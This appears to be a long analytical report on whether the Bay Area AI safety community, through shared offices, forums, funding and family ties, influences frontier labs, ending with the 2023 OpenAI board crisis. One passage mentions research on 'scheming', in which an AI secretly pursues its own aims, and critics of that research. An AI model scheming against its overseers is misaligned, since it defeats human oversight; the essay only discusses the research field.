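Lightcone's keycard records are the closest thing to an independent measurement. They show how many different members used the office each week, but not whom they met or what they did as a result. Pace also interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of benefits he hadn't known about, but he did not publish what they were. Constellation's building manager is supposed to monitor the use of desks and meeting rooms, which would produce information similar to the keycard records.

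Hires are easier to count, and Constellation claims that dozens of people from its programmes have gone on to safety jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood and the British and American government institutes. It gives no breakdown, so the number who joined frontier labs is unclear. A bigger problem is that a competitive fellowship picks people whom a lab might have hired anyway. A fair test would check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place got similar jobs. Fellowships may well help people get jobs at the labs, but working there may change these people more than they influence the lab.

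Constellation makes a stronger claim about research, that some papers "only exist because their authors met at Constellation" and that others improved because researchers on neighbouring problems helped each other. It features four papers beside this claim, including *Subliminal Learning*, about how language models pass on traits through hidden signals in data, and *Persona Vectors*, about monitoring and controlling a model's character. It does not say which of the four would not exist otherwise. The authors could settle this by explaining how they met and whether they had other ways of finding each other. Some might have met through a lab's own fellowship, in which case the lab would deserve part of the credit.

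On its donation page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*, the centre reports that many researchers say collaboration there has improved their work or changed its direction. This is plausible, and it agrees with the account of the Lightcone user who learned three times as fast. But the centre is asking for money, and people who did not benefit are less likely to send feedback. Assigning desks at random, as researchers have done in other workplaces, would separate the effect of sitting near other people from the effect of admitting people who would have done good work anywhere.

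The best evidence that any of these places influenced someone at a lab comes from Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic. He says that talking to safety researchers at Constellation was "an essential part" of how he formed his views on the threats from AI and on which research matters most. Most claims of this kind don't come from a named person describing a change in their own thinking. But Constellation chose the quotation to promote itself, and in it Marks doesn't mention any decision by Anthropic or say whom he spoke to, when, or whether he already worked there. If he formed those views before he was hired, the conversations influenced a future lab employee rather than a current one.

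On that evidence, Constellation probably contributed to the views of at least one person who now works at a lab, partly through in-person contact. The verdict on lab decisions is *no influence shown*. Constellation's own claims cover papers, careers and research directions, but no postponed release or rewritten safety policy. Its silence is only weak evidence that it had no such influence, since lab employees would talk less freely over lunch there if it advertised having changed their employers' plans.

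## Online forums compared with meeting in person

The shared offices in Berkeley are worth their rent only if people influence each other more in person than in writing. The safety community also has two busy websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers in London see an argument as soon as readers in Berkeley do. Economists have tested what meeting in person adds, but they studied scientists and technology firms in general, not AI labs. In the best of these studies, who met whom was close to random, which removes much of the selection bias.

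### Finding people to work with

People usually choose their neighbours, but *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies laboratories that mostly couldn't. In 1996 a French research institute reported that asbestos causes cancer, and the government then banned it from public buildings. The Jussieu university campus in Paris was full of asbestos, so its laboratories moved in five waves between 1997 and 2014, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. Some ended up beside strangers, and others lost neighbours they had worked with for years.

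Catalini matched 39,527 publications to where the laboratories were. Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those in different buildings. Once the asbestos work began to determine the laboratories' locations, the same crude comparison showed a gap of only 14%, too small to distinguish from chance. He takes this as a sign that many laboratories now had neighbours they wouldn't have chosen.

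His main estimate compares how likely each pair of laboratories was to publish together before and after a move. The moves brought 383 pairs into the same building, which made them about 3.5 times as likely to publish together. The chance was small to begin with, since only 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in a typical year. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for instance because they worked on different topics.

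The moves also separated 248 pairs of laboratories, which had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. Catalini argues that the main obstacle is finding out who is worth working with, and that once two groups know this, they can carry on by email. Separated laboratories did drift apart in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, while new neighbours grew more alike. By analogy, a safety researcher who leaves Berkeley might keep their friends at Anthropic for years but gradually stop working on the same problems.

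Even a very short meeting can help. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School with about 400 researchers interested in grants for medical imaging. To apply, researchers had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly assigned them to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to each other beside posters.

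Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms. This 75% increase amounts to about one extra joint application for every 800 pairs, and its statistical significance is borderline. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the effect is about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

Afterwards, every participant received a booklet with the contact details and posters of everyone who had attended on any night. People who had been in different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room, but they still teamed up less often. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing a meeting with a document. But a booklet of hundreds of posters is easier to ignore than a good essay, so the experiment probably overstates the advantage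 of meeting in person.

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same researchers' publications for six years. Pairs who had talked and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together. Pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer and cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues read as a sign of competition. In the short term, however, the effect on joint grant applications had been strongest among people in the same clinical area. Meeting may therefore help two specialists apply for a grant together without leading to long-term collaboration.

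Clancy, who reviews this kind of research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that physical closeness matters a lot for starting relationships and much less once they exist. Few new collaborations began at the Lightcone Offices, which fits the second part of that conclusion better than the first.

### Twenty metres or thirteen miles

The distances in these studies are short compared with those across the Bay Area. Laboratories at Jussieu were on average about 170 metres apart. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups in one building, which was among the largest technology co-working spaces in the United States. The managers filled empty offices from a waiting list, so start-ups had little control over who their neighbours were.

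Roche and colleagues tracked which software tools each start-up used on its website and when it adopted them. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool that another already used if their offices were within 20 metres of each other. Beyond 20 metres, a start-up on the same floor had no more influence than one on a different floor. The range increased to about 30 metres when the walk between two offices passed through a kitchen or another common area.

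The building also held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and its managers recorded who came. Neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches. The effects on adoption were largest between start-ups that went to the same events but were unlike each other. This suggests that a safety researcher and a product manager might learn from each other if they attended the same lunch. But Constellation is in Berkeley, 13 miles from OpenAI in San Francisco. On the scale that Roche and colleagues measured, a researcher at Constellation is close to the other people there but no closer to OpenAI's staff than someone in Boston is.

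People also meet outside their offices. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) measured these meetings using smartphone locations from 2016 and 2017 for roughly 51,500 people who worked for patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University, an area that includes San Francisco and Oakland. The study counted a meeting whenever the phones of two people from different firms were in the same place at the same time. It then checked whether firms whose workers met more often cited each other's patents more.

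Firms arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, so a simple correlation between meetings and patent citations would be weak evidence that meetings cause citations. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at the businesses next door to each pair of firms they studied. If workers from these neighbours, which are in unrelated industries, keep ending up in the same places, the reason is probably roads, housing and coffee shops that also bring together workers from the original pair. Using only this part of the variation in meetings, they estimated that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would cut patent citations by about 8%.

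Atkin and colleagues also estimated that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by about 5%. According to Vereckey's *New study quantifies the impact of face-to-face interactions on innovation*, the falls would be about 35% and 12% if half stayed at home. These effects are modest, since most of the citations would remain. Also, two phones in the same café don't prove that their owners spoke. But this is the best evidence that living in the same region, as opposed to the same building, moves ideas between companies. The researchers think most of what they measured came from chance encounters.

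### From sharing ideas to changing a decision

With joint papers, grant applications, software tools and patent citations, the person who is influenced usually gains from it. A start-up that copies its neighbour's error-tracking software gets better error tracking, but a lab that postpones a model because a friend in Berkeley is worried gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. None of these studies measured whether requests from outsiders, particularly requests to slow down, led an organisation to change its policy.

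*Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (Shue, 2013) provides the nearest evidence on company decisions. Harvard Business School used to assign its students to sections at random. Shue found that executives from the same section later ran their companies more similarly than executives from different sections of the same year, especially in how they paid managers and acquired other firms. The similarity was more than twice as strong in the year after an alumni reunion.

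Shue's study shows that personal ties influenced decisions at the top of companies, among executives whom chance had brought together. The reunions also suggest that an occasional meeting can revive a tie, even between executives who live far apart. But these executives were peers who faced similar problems, and each had power over a company. A safety researcher asking a lab to accept a burdensome restriction is in a weaker position than an old classmate explaining how they structured an acquisition.

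### Influence by text

Many alignment researchers talk to each other on LessWrong, and some publish their findings mainly there, or at least there first. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a would-be member must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that having a job in AI alignment isn't enough, so a lab's alignment researchers can't join automatically.

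The clearest sign of the forums' reach is the number of people whose careers began with something they read. Many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field. This is a large effect, and it did not require anyone to be in Berkeley. But these accounts may overstate it, because readers who found the same essays unconvincing are less likely to be prominent safety researchers, and people already drawn to strange arguments about the future were more likely to read them.

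Lab staff argue on the forums as well as read them. For example, Oliver Habryka and a DeepMind safety researcher disagreed in the comments on LessWrong about what the researcher had told Habryka in private. Such exchanges are useful to outsiders because a lab employee has to answer an objection in front of other experts, and anyone can check the wording later.

But lab employees can't always write what they think. Transformer reports that from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish or post online. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most of their comments were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company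 set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

These controls restrict lab employees more than outsiders on the forums. An outsider can publish an argument that everyone at a lab reads, but an employee who agrees may not be able to say so publicly, or to explain what would have to change for the lab to act. The employee might say it over dinner, where confidentiality agreements still apply but no communications department reviews the conversation beforehand. This may be the best reason to think that personal contact gives outsiders something they can't get from the forums, though a phone call between two people who already trust each other would do nearly as well.

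A forum post is easier to trace than a conversation, because its date and wording are fixed. Showing that a post changed a lab's decision is still hard, since a high score on LessWrong measures only what other users liked.

### The complaint that the field talks to itself

Critics say the forums mostly carry ideas between people who already agree. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, raised the matter on LessWrong in 2023. He had asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. Common answers were that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

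Krueger warned that some established academics conclude from claims popular on LessWrong that its users are very confident and know very little. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, says academics have traditionally been suspicious of the community in the way people are suspicious of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." She and other specialists in language processing have also seen many newcomers enter mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Some of these specialists complain that the newcomers ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods.

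A more serious worry is that a close community will believe its own results too easily. One group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with experiments 50 years ago that tried to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to see language and read too much into what the animals did. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on scheming, and most of these authors are convinced that very powerful AI is near. The critics want stricter standards because they take the risk seriously.

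The usual reply is that the field can't wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he says is "like three years in the rest of the world." Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, defends working with people he already knows because he doesn't have to vet them. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

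Hobbhahn makes a good argument against waiting for a journal, but it doesn't justify writing only for friends. Most machine-learning researchers now put their papers online before review, and their colleagues see the important ones on social media long before the conference. Safety researchers could do the same and still reach strangers. Altair's argument is about the effort of vetting strangers, and it fairly describes how all small fields work, but researchers who don't vet strangers never hear their objections.

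The forums' insularity probably limits their influence on labs more than it once did. As the labs have grown, they have hired many engineers and managers who trained at universities or other technology companies and may share the academics' suspicion. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports the AI safety field, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's faults.

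### The party and the tweet

DeepMind's early fundraising seems to show the value of meeting in person. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were setting up the company in London, went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. They needed an investor willing to back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Peter Thiel, a billionaire who helped to fund the institute, seemed a good prospect. Hassabis has described meeting him at a party at Thiel's house and talking about chess instead of asking for money. The conversation got him a proper meeting, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first large investors.

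The contact, the request and the result are all fairly clear in this case. The conference at least contributed to Thiel's decision to invest, though another investor might have come forward later. However, Thiel was deciding whether to fund a lab, which is different from a lab changing its plans. The case is also little evidence that living in the Bay Area matters, since Hassabis and Legg flew in from another continent and needed only a few days there.

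In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's tweet doesn't mention Yudkowsky's writing, though people often treat it as a tribute to that writing. His remark about DeepMind's funding presumably refers to the introduction to Thiel, which happened in person. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who regarded the race to build AGI as a disaster. As one of OpenAI's founders, Altman knew why it started, so his word on that is some evidence. But he named no essay, conversation or date, so the tweet can't show how much of Yudkowsky's influence came through text.

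People cannot control what their audience does next, whether they make their case in person or in an essay. If Altman was even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create two of the companies that now worry him most, much as Habryka feared.

Writing alone can persuade people that AI is dangerous or lead them to change careers, and it reaches far more people than any office could hold. Meeting in person helps most when two people don't know each other yet, when one of them gets more requests than they can answer, or when one of them can't put their doubts in writing. A conference or reunion is often enough for this. The main argument for living nearby all year is therefore that outsiders may happen to meet lab employees they would never have thought to contact, but Mox has struggled to get those employees to visit, even though it is in the same city as the labs.

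## Money and family ties between safety funders and labs

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the two organisations to talk productively, partly because both were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

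### The 2017 grant

When OpenAI was a small non-profit, it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement, with $10 million a year in general support for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant rested more on the partnership than on the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

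Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading lab would matter far more than groups that only worked on the risks. It had once disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, since keeping some breakthroughs secret might prove safer. But Open Philanthropy found that OpenAI had since published material closer to its own view, and it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. This makes it harder to credit the grant with anything the two agreed on later.

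At the end of its announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. It did not say whether it had asked those two, or mention any arrangement for people with personal ties to stay out of the decision. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before it was published.

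### What OpenAI did differently

Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". One such difference was that OpenAI put a funder on its board after asking only for research money. Open Philanthropy's proposal was specific and came before the decision, so its influence was decisive. It is less clear how much of that influence came from the money. A defender of the grant who later reread correspondence from the time thought that Sam Altman had been glad to have Karnofsky involved and was not trading a board seat for the grant.

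As a board member, Karnofsky had a vote, which is formal power. The same defender wrote that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is difficult to establish what any one director achieved. That is true of most boards, but the defender named no decision that Karnofsky influenced. Beyond the seat itself, the verdict is *no influence shown*.

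The Amodeis' departure is some evidence that Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board failed to secure the attention to safety he had joined to secure. They left with nearly a dozen colleagues in late 2020, while he was still a director. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, report that they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI under Altman was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research.

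But they had reasons besides safety. A 2026 Wall Street Journal feature by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, describes years of quarrels over power and credit. When Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. A director with a strong interest in safety probably could not have settled that dispute.

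Karnofsky's family ties also made him an awkward overseer. He married Daniela Amodei the year before she joined OpenAI. She became its vice-president of safety and policy in May 2020, according to Jewish News' *Meet the Jewish siblings behind Anthropic*. If he still had the oversight role described in 2017, he was by then overseeing his wife's work. Hagey and Jin also report that Altman accused the Amodei siblings of encouraging colleagues to send negative feedback about him to the board, which included Karnofsky, and that the siblings denied it.

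Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. He was no longer a member when the board fired Altman in November 2023.

### The house in Glen Park

Karnofsky seems to have first influenced Dario Amodei through his website, GiveWell. Amodei discovered it after his father died in 2006, and its writing introduced him to effective altruism, according to Infobae's *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular* (2026). The Infobae article is a Spanish summary of *They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird*, a Wall Street Journal profile by Jin, Zeff and Hagey (2026).

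In 2013 Daniela Amodei returned to San Francisco to work for the payments company Stripe, and moved into a shared house in the Glen Park neighbourhood with her brother and Karnofsky. Infobae reports that more than half of Anthropic's founding team passed through the house. No shared office in Berkeley has a comparable connection to a lab's founding. But people choose housemates they already like and agree with, so the house may have attracted future founders more than it influenced them.

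One argument at the house comes close to the kind of influence that people claim for the Bay Area. Brockman had met Daniela at Stripe and began visiting the house. Through Karnofsky, he became interested in some of the ideas behind effective altruism. According to To Vima, he argued in early 2016 that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who was then at Google, doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions. Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

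Two people from outside OpenAI privately pressed Brockman, one of its co-founders, on a specific question in a living room. He does not seem to have been persuaded. He came away believing that the pair didn't want the public to know what was happening, and years later he saw the exchange as an example of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The visits gave the house a little influence over Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, but OpenAI gained more because it hired residents. Brockman had tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for the founding team in 2015. Dario joined in mid-2016, impressed by the talent OpenAI had hired, and Brockman later recruited Daniela Amodei as well.

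### Anthropic's early backers

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. Two of its first investors were Jaan Tallinn, who later lent Lightcone the money for its Berkeley venue, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later invested far more, $500 million, but its shares carried no votes. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers.

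Moskovitz's stake is harder to value. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, estimates that he invested $20–50 million and that his share was worth between $4.8 billion and $14.9 billion in March 2026. The range is so wide that it is little more than a guess, but even the low end would be a very large return.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He began working on the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's written commitment to add safeguards as its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. He reports to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder.

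Long before that, Karnofsky had disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists about 264,500 options and restricted stock units that he holds himself. His wife's total, which includes them, is about 241 million shares. His own holding is about a tenth of one per cent of the couple's stake, so any judgement about his independence has to start with her shares.

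### How the conflict of interest works

These ties can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Suppose a donor owns $10 billion of shares in a lab and gives away 5% of their value, or $500 million, every year. The donor's foundation pays a small group $2 million to test the lab's models. The group finds and publishes a serious flaw, and the shares fall by 10%. The donor now has $450 million to give each year, so the $2 million grant has cost the donor's other causes $50 million a year.

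The donor may still want the truth, and has a strong reason to if they fear an AI catastrophe. But everyone in the chain can work out which findings would hurt the donor's interests. The foundation's staff may prefer research that helps the lab over research that embarrasses it, and the testers may soften a finding because they need another grant next year. This can happen without any instruction from the donor, so there may be no written record of it.

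Personal ties add a second pressure. If a grant officer at Coefficient Giving funds criticism of Anthropic's scaling policy, the target is work by a man who helped found Coefficient. The officer may know him, and may one day want a job at Anthropic, where he works. Coefficient also funds Constellation, whose staff support Anthropic's fellowship programme, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which reports on Anthropic. Because of these overlaps, a favourable judgement on Anthropic from this network deserves less weight than the same judgement from someone with no stake in the company, though the overlaps don't show that anyone has suppressed anything.

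### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and the safety community has used it. The 2017 announcement disclosed which of the people involved lived together, so readers could discount Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI. But disclosure helps only people who can act on it. A rival applicant could not have learned from it whether those ties had affected the decision.

Recusal is a stronger safeguard, but it works badly when the person with the tie runs the organisation. Even if Karnofsky had left the room while his staff discussed OpenAI, they would have known that their director was about to join its board. His resignation from that board in 2021 was a cleaner solution, but it deprived Open Philanthropy of the influence it had made the grant to obtain.

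Longterm Wiki reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. Dario Amodei has placed 4.6 million of his Anthropic shares, worth about $380 million at the flotation price, in donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by a charity, where the donor gives up ownership but can recommend grants. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei still votes these shares under proxy agreements.

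Donating shares removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity then loses money if the price falls. In the example above, good causes would still lose $50 million. Only selling the shares removes the financial stake. A foundation that sold early would have missed most of Anthropic's growth, which is presumably why so few people want to sell.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to check the board and can appoint a majority of the directors, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". If Anthropic thinks trustees should have no financial stake in its success, it is hard to see why outside evaluators should depend on funders who have one.

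### After the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that, according to Jewish News, raised a record $93.5 billion. The price rose 30% in the first hours but fell back close to where it started by the end of the next day. Daniela and Dario Amodei each still held more than $21 billion of stock.

Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An article on Freedom Bunker about the Wall Street Journal profile describes the siblings' pledge more narrowly, as 80% of their founding equity, and values it at more than $17 billion each. The seven own nearly equal stakes, so their pledges total roughly $119 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW, a technology news site.

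Employees have pledged shares too. The New Indian Express's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of them take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches their donations. The employees' pledges, the founders' pledges and the new fund together make up about 20% of the company's shares, all meant for the public good.

Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare rather than AI safety. But the safety field is small, and 1% of the founders' pledges would be more than $1 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does about half of his giving, made $41 million in grants in 2024. The flotation also makes the wealth easier to spend. Tallinn had said that difficulty selling his shares was a big constraint on his philanthropy.

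Coefficient Giving is likely to handle much of the new giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts that it and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main vehicles for the money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He is right, but he may soon be funding the companies' critics with money from the companies' founders. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem. According to its own announcement, Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, now sits on its board and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices.

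TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI now depends on how investors value frontier AI companies. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, the public would want more outside testing, but the shares that fund it would probably be falling. The community already lost a major donor suddenly when FTX collapsed, which led to demands for the return of grants from its charitable fund. An interviewee in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* said such clawbacks would not happen again, because nobody could reclaim donations of legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed. A collapse would still put future donations at risk.

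Anthropic's own fund raises the problem in a simpler form. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so an evaluator of Anthropic that took money from it would be taking money from the company under evaluation. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That is about 847 million shares, or some $70 billion at the flotation price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, and that the shares can't be used for lobbying or political giving. The main use it gives as an example is helping workers displaced by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that, when the fund was announced, Anthropic had not said how it would be governed or when it would pay out.

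### Did the investment buy influence?

People in the safety community who backed Anthropic have a serious argument that the founders were going to build the company anyway, so it was better for them to have friends among their shareholders than to depend on venture capitalists who only wanted a profit. They argued that the founders would listen to these friends, whose gains would pay for safety research. One critic of the investment conceded that if the community had refused to help, it would have alienated the founders and lost influence over their work.

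Tallinn has argued much of this himself in an online exchange with critics. He thinks Anthropic could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and that its founders turned to people like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. He had also worried that investing would signal approval, and discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky beforehand. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly because he shared that worry and partly because he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

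If Tallinn is right that the founders could easily have replaced him, his investment did little to speed up AI, but it also gave him little leverage, because founders who can get the same money elsewhere don't have to accept an investor's conditions. He could still have influenced them through friendship and trust, but he might have had that influence without owning a share.

Safety funders have even less formal power. Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic carried no voting rights. According to Anthropic, a company owned by its seven founders has held 50.1% of the votes on most matters since Anthropic went public. The trust appoints most of the directors. A charity that inherits a co-founder's shares will not gain voting control.

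That leaves access and goodwill, and there is little evidence that either one influenced Anthropic. Karnofsky certainly had contact with the company, since he has been married to its president for as long as it has existed. But showing influence also requires showing that a request changed Anthropic's plans, and the investors have not pointed to a decision that Anthropic made differently because they asked. Karnofsky's work on the scaling policy since 2025 doesn't count, because he is now an employee. The verdict on the investments is *no influence shown*.

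Goodwill also influences the investor. One critic told Tallinn that backing a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later, and suggested that he publish his doubts about a start-up before investing. This would be a useful rule for any donor who funds both a lab and its critics. Outsiders could compare the dated list of concerns with what the lab did next and what the donor was still willing to say after the shares had gone up.

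## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning him. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people at the time took the dismissal for a coup by the movement.

The directors removed Altman by a vote, so his removal was an exercise of formal power rather than informal influence, even if it was a coup. Toner and McCauley may well have brought the safety community's ideas into the boardroom, but crediting the wider community in Berkeley would require separate evidence that an outsider changed a director's vote.

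Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed against the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, under oath on 1 October 2025. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records that the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours, but it was deciding Musk's claims and did not have to judge whether the board had been right about Altman.

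### The six directors

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Tie to the safety community | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | No formal tie | San Francisco |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and chair of the board | Had visited the shared house in Glen Park | San Francisco |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people | San Francisco |
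| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Sat on the board of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company | Bay Area |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had served on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed effective altruist projects | Unclear |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked for Open Philanthropy | Washington, D.C. |

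Toner, who had the clearest ties to the community, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. She worked at a research centre in Washington, D.C., and Sutskever believed she lived there at least part of the time. He didn't know where McCauley lived. He had not dealt with either of them often in 2023, and he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. He didn't think either woman had attended every meeting in person.

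The two directors with links to effective altruism spent the least time near the lab. The four who worked in the Bay Area split evenly. Sutskever and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, while Altman and Brockman were the directors the board acted against.

The board had six directors, so a majority required four votes. Toner and McCauley had two, so to win a vote they also needed D'Angelo and one of OpenAI's own executives.

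### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They argued that a promise is easier to believe if keeping it requires a sacrifice. One example was Anthropic, which had given up the chance to release first by holding back its chatbot, Claude. They contrasted this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had set off a rush among its competitors.

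Sutskever recalled two years later that the paper praised Anthropic. He had found this strange for an OpenAI director to write, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. Toner has since said that Altman misled other directors to try to push her out.

The quarrel over Toner's paper is poor evidence of a plot against Altman, though it is sometimes told as the start of one. A director secretly planning to remove the chief executive would have been foolish to criticise his company in print a month earlier, and Sutskever, whose vote she needed, was willing to see her leave the board. If Toner is right about how Altman responded, the paper mattered mainly because his response gave the directors another reason to distrust him.

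### Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said he hadn't planned it because it wasn't feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. It became feasible after several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons as far as he remembered.

Toner also testified that events began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than to any single act.

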